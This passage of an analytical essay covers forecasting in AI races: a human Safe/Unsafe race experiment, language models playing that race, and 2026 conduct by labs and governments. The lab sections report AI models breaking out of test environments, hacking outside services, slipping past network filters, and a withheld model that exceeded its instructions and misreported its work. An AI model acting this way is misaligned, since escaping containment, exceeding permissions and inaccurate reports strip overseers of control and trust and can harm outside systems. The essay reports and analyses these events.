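People who wanted only money could have behaved the same way whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. At both levels, a player who expects the rival always to choose Unsafe does better by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe. The maximum risk also matters little to someone who chooses Unsafe only once. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe in one round out of nine wins the whole prize. That strategy is worth about 103 units when the maximum is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

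Participants may also have valued winning for its own sake. At 60%, always choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival pays 48.6, less than the 59 from playing Safe. If beating the other person outright is worth another 50 pence (25 units) to a participant, Unsafe becomes worth 73.6. The researchers set the payments but did not control how much each participant cared about winning. Enmity between labs has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

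Participants may also have misunderstood the game, although they had to pass a comprehension test within five attempts. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking players before each round what they expect their rival to do. Fernández Domingos and Han asked about expectations only in a survey after the race.

### Small stakes, individuals and private risk

It is unclear how far results from a race for £2 apply to companies worth billions. Every condition offered the same prize, so the experiment did not test how behaviour changes with the stakes. People may gamble more freely with small sums, but they may also care more about winning when the prize is large.

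The players were individuals with an average age of 28, who had two minutes for each decision. A lab has lawyers, safety staff and a board, and may take months over a release. That could bring its decisions closer to what the payoffs favour, or move them further away if the people involved want different things.

A setback in this game affects only the player who suffers it, whereas many of the race models concern a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A player who falls behind an Unsafe rival loses the prize but faces no danger from the rival's recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the study's limitations.

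Sharing the danger does not guarantee caution either. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which groups of six people received €40 each and had to pay a total of €120 towards climate protection. If a group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. At 90%, only about half of the groups reached the target, even though a person who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20 for certain, while members of a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €4 each. The players had no rival to beat, so the experiment does not show how people would behave in a race with a shared catastrophe.

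Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment does not test this, because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed. To measure the effect of competition, they would need some participants to play alone or for a smaller prize.

### Language models in the same race

Forecasters sometimes have people role-play the parties to a conflict, and language models would make this much cheaper. In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how seven language models play the same race. The table gives the rate of Unsafe play for the five models with published figures at each risk level, and for people from the second round onwards:

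| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, which is much closer to what the payoffs favour than the human pattern is. A more capable model could therefore be a worse stand-in for people. Whether it would be a better stand-in for a lab depends on how closely labs follow their incentives.

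A language model can match the average human choice while responding to different facts about the race. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe in 54% of the first five rounds, and people did so in 56%. Pham and colleagues then trained a statistical model on each population to predict its next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. It supplied 51% for Sonnet 5, whose average was far from the human one. GPT-5.4 nano, whose average was closest to the human one, could therefore badly mislead a government that used it to predict what would happen if labs could no longer see each other's moves.

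People also varied much more than any single language model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three of them and all of Opus 5's fell into two. Running one model hundreds of times therefore does not produce a population of different decision-makers.

Adding rivals had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. With three, four and five players, GPT-5 nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These comparisons used only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs per round also changed with the number of players.

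### Understanding the rules and reacting to the wording

A model can give a valid answer in every round without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race in 37% of cases, updated it after a move in 22%, and calculated expected payoffs in 17%. Larger models may well do better, but the study did not run these tests on the seven.

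Qwen's play also changed when the researchers told the same game as eight different stories, with the letters P and Q replacing the words Safe and Unsafe. Over whole races, the rate of Unsafe play differed from that in a neutral version by up to 34 percentage points, but only when P stood for Safe. Qwen also failed a comprehension test on these versions, so the result may not apply to a model that understands the game.

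Instructions about character had an even larger effect, including on stronger models. When Pham and colleagues changed a model's description from very cautious to very fond of risk, Unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk barely correlated with Unsafe play (−0.015). If a forecaster tells a language model to act as a reckless lab, its choices will mostly reflect that instruction. The actors in *GPS-Bench* had the same weakness.

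### Simulating responses to a policy

To simulate a new policy, a forecaster describes it in a language model's prompt and compares the answers with those from a prompt without it. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) shows that this can go wrong because changing the prompt also changes what the model assumes about conditions the prompt doesn't state. If a prompt says that liability has quadrupled, for instance, the model may infer that a serious accident has occurred. The simulated lab would then respond to the accident as well as to the law. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model what the experiment varies, so that it has less to guess.

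A simulation that produces realistic averages may still not reliably predict the effects of a policy change. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had GPT-4.1 play sixteen characters in a repeated game of cooperation. Average cooperation fell within the target range in three of four conditions. But raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90% increased cooperation by an estimated 8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −17 to +33. In a version without characters, replacing and moving one passage of the prompt raised cooperation from 0 of 40 cases to 37 of 40. Nakajima, an investor working alone, tested only one older model, but also cites a comparison by Li and Ji with 59,508 human participants. It found that making simulated people more realistic did not reliably make the predicted effects of interventions more accurate.

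Language models have done better when researchers asked them to forecast a result instead of acting it out. Nakajima reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues gave models descriptions of 70 survey experiments, and that the models' forecasts of 469 effects correlated strongly with the real effects but overestimated their size. Forecasts about AI races may be harder because several theoretical results are surprising, such as Fudenberg and Koh's finding that better monitoring can prolong a race. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that language models fail systematically when a policy's true effect is counter-intuitive.

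Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language models in two competitive games tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity. If models standing in for labs did the same, a voluntary agreement to slow down could last longer in simulation than it would in reality.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), an early simulation of AI regulation, had language models play a regulator, a developer and a user. In one version, users could see the regulator's reputation and make their trust depend on it. This encouraged trust, strict regulation and safe development with GPT-4o, but led to low trust with Mistral Large. A government deciding whether to publish its regulator's record would therefore have received opposite advice depending on which model the simulation used.

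Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o combined the payoffs in the prompt with what it had learned about how real users, regulators and developers behave. If so, its answers partly extrapolate from past behaviour, so Lucas's critique applies to them.

Researchers can correct some of these errors by comparing simulated answers with human ones and adjusting for the difference. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that informal checks of realism can't rule out systematic bias, and that statistical adjustment depends on conditions that researchers must justify. Researchers simulating a survey can put the same questions to a sample of real people, but those simulating a lab would need records of how real labs responded to similar policies, and few such records exist.

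## The conduct of labs and governments as a test of their assumed goals

A simulated lab pursues whatever objective the researcher gives it, so only the conduct of real labs and governments can show whether the assumed objectives are right. The record is short, but it grew quickly in 2026. Labs paused training, withheld a nearly finished model and asked for restrictions on their own industry. The US government made it easier to sell AI chips to China and five months later restricted foreign access to American AI models. Most of these decisions are consistent with more than one objective.

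### What each objective predicts

The race models suggest three candidate objectives for a lab:

- winning the prize that goes to the leader
- avoiding a catastrophe that would hit the lab along with everyone else
- protecting its standing, meaning its reputation, revenue and legal position

Real labs probably mix all three, but the pure versions give clearer predictions:

| Would the lab... | Prize | Catastrophe | Standing |
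|---|---|---|---|
| slow down training that outsiders cannot see? | Only to protect its lead | Yes, if that lowers the total risk | Only after a public failure or a legal threat |
| withhold a flawed model? | Only if the flaw would cost it the lead | Yes, if the flaw adds to the risk | Yes, if customers or courts would punish the flaw |
| call for limits on all labs? | Yes, if they slow its rivals more | Yes, if someone checks compliance | Yes, if they are mild or improve its image |

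Anyone writing these predictions now already knows what happened, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. Conduct depends on beliefs as well as goals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a lab that fears a catastrophe may still race if it expects its rival to race regardless.

Commey writes a private lab's objective in a form that shows why the evidence is hard to read:

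π − χJ

Suppose a lab maximizes π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm done to everyone, and χ is the share of that harm that the lab counts as its own. Releasing a model now would earn 10 and cause expected harm of 20, while two more months of work would cut the profit to 8 and the harm to 5. The lab waits if 8 − 5χ is greater than 10 − 20χ, which means χ must be above about 0.13. But if an early release would also bring lawsuits costing 3, releasing now would earn only 7, and the lab would wait even if χ were zero. An outsider who sees the lab wait therefore cannot tell whether it did so because it cares about the harm or because it wants to avoid the lawsuits.

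How much a lab gives up also matters. In the baseline of Gan's three-lab model, a lab loses 2.75% of its value if it alone finishes a month late. A two-week delay would reduce its value by about 1.3%, and a six-week delay by about 3.8%. A lab that wanted only the prize would therefore accept a two-week delay to remove a 2% chance of a court order that shut it down permanently.

### Promises and proposals

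In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A lab that wanted to win the AI race would do this, but so might one that feared a catastrophe and thought pausing alone would achieve little. A lab concerned with its reputation would have to weigh the damage from abandoning a well-known promise against the customers it would lose by keeping it.

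Anthropic also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will always refuse. But conditional restraint is what sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a lab that sincerely wanted to slow down could make the same offer as one that expected a refusal.

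On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to pace development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost at once, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the idea. President Trump was sceptical. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which describes these replies, points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia.

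Huang's reply fits a profit motive, but the labs' replies are harder to interpret because a joint slowdown could be profitable for them. Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor cited by UA.News, argues that each more capable model costs far more to develop, so labs that stopped racing could show investors a clearer path to profit. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competitors who agree to slow down may be forming a cartel.

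The details of the labs' proposals reveal more about their goals than their general agreement does. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei asked for a law under which government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that superintelligence should have a flexible ceiling that rises as safety methods improve. They did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A lab that feared a catastrophe would want someone to check its rivals, so Amodei's proposal fits the goal of avoiding one better than OpenAI's does.

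Calling for regulation could also suit a lab that wanted to stay ahead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competition. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI is open and the public distrusts the industry.

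OpenAI's support for stricter state law can also be read in two ways. Its *Pacing our model development* called for changes to SB 53, California's AI safety law, that would require labs to monitor frontier models during training. OpenAI already does this, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A legal requirement would make OpenAI's rivals pay this cost too. The same newsletter that proposed the changes announced that OpenAI had joined an AI infrastructure project in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts, so the company does not seem to expect a long pause.

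Signing the White House Accord in September committed the companies to very little. Their representatives met administration officials on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January. A lab concerned only with its standing and a lab that feared a catastrophe would both meet these deadlines. The two are more likely to act differently if an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix and unknown outside the company.

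### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

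The pause is evidence against the purest version of the prize objective, because it delayed models that OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI said that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It held back its largest run longest, and customers could not see that run. A lab that feared a catastrophe would act this way, but a lab concerned only with its standing also had good reason to pause, because the hack was public and affected other companies.

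Anthropic reacted differently to a similar problem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both reported incidents in which test models reached outside systems. The labs may have had different objectives, or Anthropic may have trusted its safeguards more or faced less outside pressure. A forecaster who assumed that every lab had the same objective and beliefs would have been wrong about one of them.

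The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models.

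OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing over security concerns. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying they found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and cut off internet access before restarting.

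In Gan's baseline, a lab would lose about 1% of its value from an 11-day delay, so even a lab that wanted only the prize could have judged the repairs worthwhile. A lab that cared only about avoiding a catastrophe might have waited for outsiders to check the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the two groups said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

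OpenAI announced the pause within five days of the incident but did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after restarting. A company protecting its image would announce a pause sooner than a restart, because pausing looks responsible and restarting does not. The delay could also have been innocent, since the tests had uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and responsible researchers usually give maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Whatever the reason, a rival holding back because it thought OpenAI was still paused would have relied on outdated news for three weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays make pacing harder to sustain.

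### One model withheld and another released

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model had continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes the pressure on OpenAI at the time. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Anthropic launched a competing model the same day.

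OpenAI's withdrawal of a model on the day a competitor launched one is consistent with wanting to beat rivals, avoid a catastrophe or avoid a lawsuit. A lab that wanted only to beat its rivals would not normally withdraw a product at such a time, but business customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so releasing it might not have helped OpenAI to win. Those flaws also give a lab reason to hold back if it fears a catastrophe or a lawsuit.

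OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more informative. It launched on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until the following year. According to OpenAI's safety documents, summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the new model failed to mention obstacles when reporting on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In early tests, it was also easier to talk into breaking its rules. It was more capable of doing damage, too. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

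OpenAI withheld one model partly because it misreported its work. Seven weeks later it released another that was, in one respect, worse at reporting its work than the model already on sale. A forecaster who concluded in September that OpenAI would not release a model with that kind of fault would have been wrong in November. The release fits the prize objective well, and it fits the standing objective if legal pressure had eased and investors had begun to matter more.

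OpenAI could still have been concerned about catastrophe when it released GPT-6.2, because the fault in that model may have been much milder, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after the early tests. It also tightened the default limits on cybersecurity requests so much that, by its own account, the new model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work, which made the product worse for some paying customers. A forecaster would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell whether OpenAI held them to the same standard.

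### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model comes closest to distinguishing between the assumed objectives. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company would not begin pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

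A lab that cared only about its standing would have little reason to slow work that customers cannot see if it had no new failure to answer for. A lab that wanted the prize would avoid a delay that reduced its value by nearly 4%. The catastrophe objective predicts this kind of restraint.

There are other explanations for the delay, however. Part of it was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief could give them to a competitor, so a lab that cared only about its lead would also want them well protected before it began. Smaller-scale research continued and made up some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November.

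Outsiders also have to take the delay on trust because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic had already mentioned it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal action. The prospectus included the delay among the risks to investors because it might slow the company's progress relative to competitors. After the listing, Anthropic presented the same delay as a sign of responsibility.

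The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, according to Tech Trenches, and 16% over the whole day, according to UA.News. But the company joined a major share index at the end of that day, which obliged some funds to buy its shares, so we can't tell from the rise whether investors saw the delay as a sacrifice.

Amodei's beliefs also affect how to interpret the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the essay's opening an "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who badly wanted to avoid a catastrophe would improve security and keep building if they believed this, but would stop if they thought that no lab knew how to control such systems. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown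 calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, even as it called for a slowdown. Amodei's belief could explain this, but a lab that wanted only to slow its rivals would act the same way.

### Chips for a rival, no models for allies

The trade models suggest three objectives for the American government: raising national income, denying China capability, and keeping other countries dependent on American supplies. In January 2026 the government switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor. It also imposed the 25% levy.

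The decision is consistent with all three objectives. Sales bring in income and keep China dependent on American chips, and case-by-case review would let the government cut off supplies later. As in the ban-or-sell example, even a government that wanted to deny China capability might sell if it expected Chinese firms to replace the chips soon.

China then limited its own firms' purchases, which a government that wanted AI capability as quickly as possible would not do. Beijing may value a domestic chip industry for its own sake. It may also have feared, with some reason, that Washington would reverse its policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration had restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and by August it was allowing them in return for 15% of the revenue. A binding American promise to keep supplying chips would lead China to relax its limits if Beijing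 feared a cutoff, but not if it wanted self-reliance regardless.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A forecaster who inferred the government's objective from the outcome would conclude that it wanted to cut off Americans too, which is very unlikely.

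The order fits a goal of denying others a dangerous capability, since it was reportedly prompted by such models' ability to find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. It fits poorly with a goal of lasting influence. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a reserve. Clayton and colleagues' theory of coercion predicts that countries will react this way. A partial substitute appeared within weeks, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 as an open model in July. When British and American government testers gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

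A single objective could still explain both decisions. Perhaps officials thought that a hacking tool was an immediate danger to everyone, while chips would help China only slowly and could be replaced anyway. But a forecaster who attributes a new belief to officials to explain each decision can fit any record, and has no basis for predicting the next decision.

The same administration also changed its approach to domestic rules. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. In September he endorsed what he called "self-policing" by the companies. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as an apparent move in the opposite direction. Concern about AI safety had grown in the meantime, so a government with a fixed aversion to risk should have become stricter.

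### Many officials or one agent

Political scientists have long argued over whether a government has an objective. Graham Allison made the classic case against treating it as a single agent in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969). Allison argued that some of what a government does results from organisations following routines. In Cuba, Soviet crews laid out missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them even though Moscow wanted secrecy. Other decisions come from bargaining between officials who want different things, and may produce a result that none of them would have chosen.

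One defence of the single-agent model comes from Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), which argues that economists should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by how realistic its assumptions are. An expert billiards player does not calculate angles, but a model in which he does will predict his shots well. Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) replies directly to Allison. It argues that the president appoints the senior officials and decides whom to listen to, so the outcome of their bargaining largely reflects what the president wants.

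Officials with different goals can together act like one agent. Suppose three officials vote on banning chip sales to a rival. They agree on the facts, but one favours a ban if the danger is worth more than half the lost income, another if it is worth more than all of it, and the third only if it is worth more than twice as much. A majority favours a ban exactly when the danger exceeds the lost income, so the government acts as if it had the middle official's objective. If the danger is worth 1.2 times the lost income, it bans the sales. Replacing the official most willing to ban sales with someone even more willing changes nothing. If the president instead replaces the middle official with someone whose limit is 1.5, the government allows the sales.

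This stops working when there are more than two options. Suppose the officials now rank a ban, sales with a levy and sales without one:

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | ban | levy | free sale |
| Finance | levy | free sale | ban |
| Trade | free sale | ban | levy |

Suppose three officials must choose between a ban, a levy and free sale, and the trade official ranks the levy last because he considers it illegal. Two of the three prefer a ban to a levy, two prefer a levy to free sale, and two prefer free sale to a ban. Each option loses to another, so the result depends on who decides the order of the votes. A forecaster could know every official's preferences and still not know the policy, and no single fixed ranking would reproduce the group's choices.

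The chip decisions of 2025 and 2026 fit Krasner's view in one respect, because the president made the key choice himself. But he made it after the Nvidia lobbying that Bloomfield and Gordon describe, so predicting it required knowing who had access to him. A change of president can replace the decisive person and most senior officials at once, so a single-agent model fitted to one administration may be useless for predicting the next, even if it predicted the first perfectly.

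Labs have routines and internal disputes too. In August, OpenAI said that after a top-priority security alert its teams would have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they could not. In September it took about two and a half hours to stop the run that had reached the chatbot. The alert may not have been top priority, but if it was, the delay shows how the organisation worked under pressure and does not show how much its leaders feared an accident.

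### Who controls a lab

A lab's objective can also change when different people gain control of the lab. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's governing non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days there was a deal to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had removed him. The board had the legal power to set OpenAI's objective, but the staff and investors could make that power impractical to use. A forecaster who relied on the non-profit's charter would have misjudged who controlled the lab.

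In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors, but the change removed the limits on investors' returns. Investors now stand to gain much more if OpenAI takes most of the market, so they have a stronger reason to push for that outcome.

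Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Before its listing, a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company could elect most of its directors. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq. Public shareholders can sell if they dislike a delay and sue if the company misleads them.

In Commey's formula, a change of control can alter χ, the share of outside harm that the lab counts. If lawsuits are left out, the lab choosing between releasing a model now and working on it for two more months waits when χ is 0.2. If new owners lower χ to 0.1, it releases at once. A forecaster who had estimated χ accurately from years of past releases would wrongly predict that the lab would wait.

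Policies can change objectives in the same way. The White House Accord might do so through its board committees. The Commerce Department's order may already have changed the aims of foreign governments, some of which now have reason to want their own AI industries almost regardless of the drawbacks. A structural model leaves out these effects unless the modeller also explains where objectives come from.

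Anthropic's delay will soon test whether the listing has changed the company. Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with security by January 2027. UA.News considers a longer pause the main risk to investors. If Anthropic extended the delay without a new incident or legal threat, and its share price fell as a result, that would be the strongest evidence so far that the company gives weight to avoiding a catastrophe. Starting in January would reveal much less, since the security work might simply be finished. Either way, outsiders would need someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, to confirm when training began.

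## How such forecasts have fared where the outcome is known

Gan's forecast that the White House Accord will not slow the race is too recent to check. Researchers have checked similar forecasts about airlines, painkiller makers, Mexican families and striking nurses, and their accuracy ranged from close agreement with the actual outcome to little better than guesswork.

### Mergers

Competition authorities have to decide whether to allow a merger before they know how it will affect prices, and some use merger simulation to predict the effect. As in Ryan's model of cement makers, an economist estimates demand from past sales and infers costs by assuming that each firm sets its most profitable price given its rivals' prices. The economist then treats the merging firms' products as having one owner and solves for the new prices.

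Suppose two firms both charge 6, and each sells 10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price), which comes to 4 units. If they compete, 6 is the most profitable price only if a unit costs 4 to make. A single owner would charge 7, because some of the customers who leave one product buy the other, and the owner now gains from that. The simulation therefore forecasts a rise of 17%, but it could be wrong about demand, costs or conduct:

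| What is really true | Price after the merger |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 7 (+17%) |
| Demand: buyers switch more readily between the two products | 7.5 (+25%) |
| Costs: the merger cuts the cost of a unit from 4 to 3 | 6.5 (+8%) |
| Conduct: the firms were already keeping prices up together | 6 (no change) |

In the demand row, each firm sells 8.8 − 2 × its own price + 1.2 × its rival's, which is still 4 units at today's prices. In the last row, the firms keep prices up together and earn a wider margin, so a unit must cost 2. Even an economist who knows demand exactly cannot tell from the old prices whether the firms compete with a unit cost of 4 or cooperate with a unit cost of 2.

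Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulated with actual prices for five airline mergers from the 1980s and found that the standard method did not generally forecast the actual prices accurately. Peters then used post-merger information to look for the causes of the errors, and concluded that airlines' departures from the assumed conduct played an important part. An earlier working paper with the same title covered six mergers and was more favourable to the method. It found that the change of ownership explained a large part of the price changes, and that costs or conduct generally explained most of the rest.

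Merger simulation did better in the Swedish painkiller market. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016) studied a merger between the only two competitors in the market's largest segment, using a simulation begun during the official investigation. In a 2013 draft, they reported a predicted price rise of up to 34% and an actual rise of 42%, or 35% relative to rivals outside the merger. In the published version, they put the actual rise at 40% and found that the models predicted it correctly or somewhat underestimated it.

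Forecasts for individual firms were less accurate. In such models, the smaller merging firm usually has more reason to raise its price, because many of the customers it loses go to the larger one. But Björnerstedt and Verboven found that both raised prices by a similar percentage. Some firms outside the merger also raised prices by more than 10%, more than the model predicted, and one of them lost market share as a result. The simulation would have misled anyone who needed to know what a particular rival would do, though it would have been useful to an authority deciding whether to allow the merger.

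### The Mexican school subsidy

In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin tried to forecast the effect of a Mexican school subsidy from the behaviour of people who had never experienced it. The subsidy programme, Progresa, began in 1997 and paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The Mexican government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a comparison group. Todd and Wolpin estimated their model on 1,362 households in the comparison villages and on 1,949 in the programme villages before payments started. They published the final version of the paper in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

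School was free, so the data contained no families that faced different prices for it. But a child at school gives up a wage, and wages varied. In a simplified version of the model, a family sends its child to school if

v > w − b

where v is the value the family places on attendance, w is the wage the child could earn and b is the subsidy. Without a subsidy, b is zero, and the share of children at school at each wage shows how v varies between families. A subsidy of 2,000 pesos should then have the same effect as a wage that is 2,000 pesos lower. Marschak's economist used bad harvests to forecast the effect of a tax in much the same way. In the full model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and which of their children will study, work or stay at home.

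The forecast attendance rates for 12- to 15-year-olds in the programme villages were within one percentage point of the actual rates. Most of these children would have attended school anyway, so predicting the change in attendance is a harder test. The model predicted that the subsidy would raise girls' attendance by about 10 points, and the measured rise was 8 to 10. It predicted a similar rise for boys, but the measured rise was smaller and usually indistinguishable from zero. The forecast of boys' attendance rate was still accurate, probably in part because the model tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points.

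Some of the error for boys may be noise, because in the full sample, which includes families with land, the effect on boys was about as large as on girls. Other errors are harder to excuse. The model overstated attendance by 7 to 8 percentage points among pupils who had finished primary school but fallen behind. It also overestimated the wages of working children, by 10% for boys and 28% for girls, which is a problem because the model uses wages to stand in for the subsidy.

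The test was not blind either, because the experiment's results were already available and Todd had co-written one of the early evaluations. *The Best of Both Worlds*, a later review by Todd and Wolpin (2023), describes a formal argument by Schorfheide and Wolpin for withholding part of the data from modellers, who otherwise tend to adjust their models until the models fit.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, questioned whether responses to wages can predict responses to subsidies. Using data from both groups of villages, they found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in child wages would have. If they are right, a forecast based only on wages should have underestimated the effect, which is not the error Todd and Wolpin made. The two teams nevertheless made similar predictions for doubling the subsidy, a policy that had not been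 tried.

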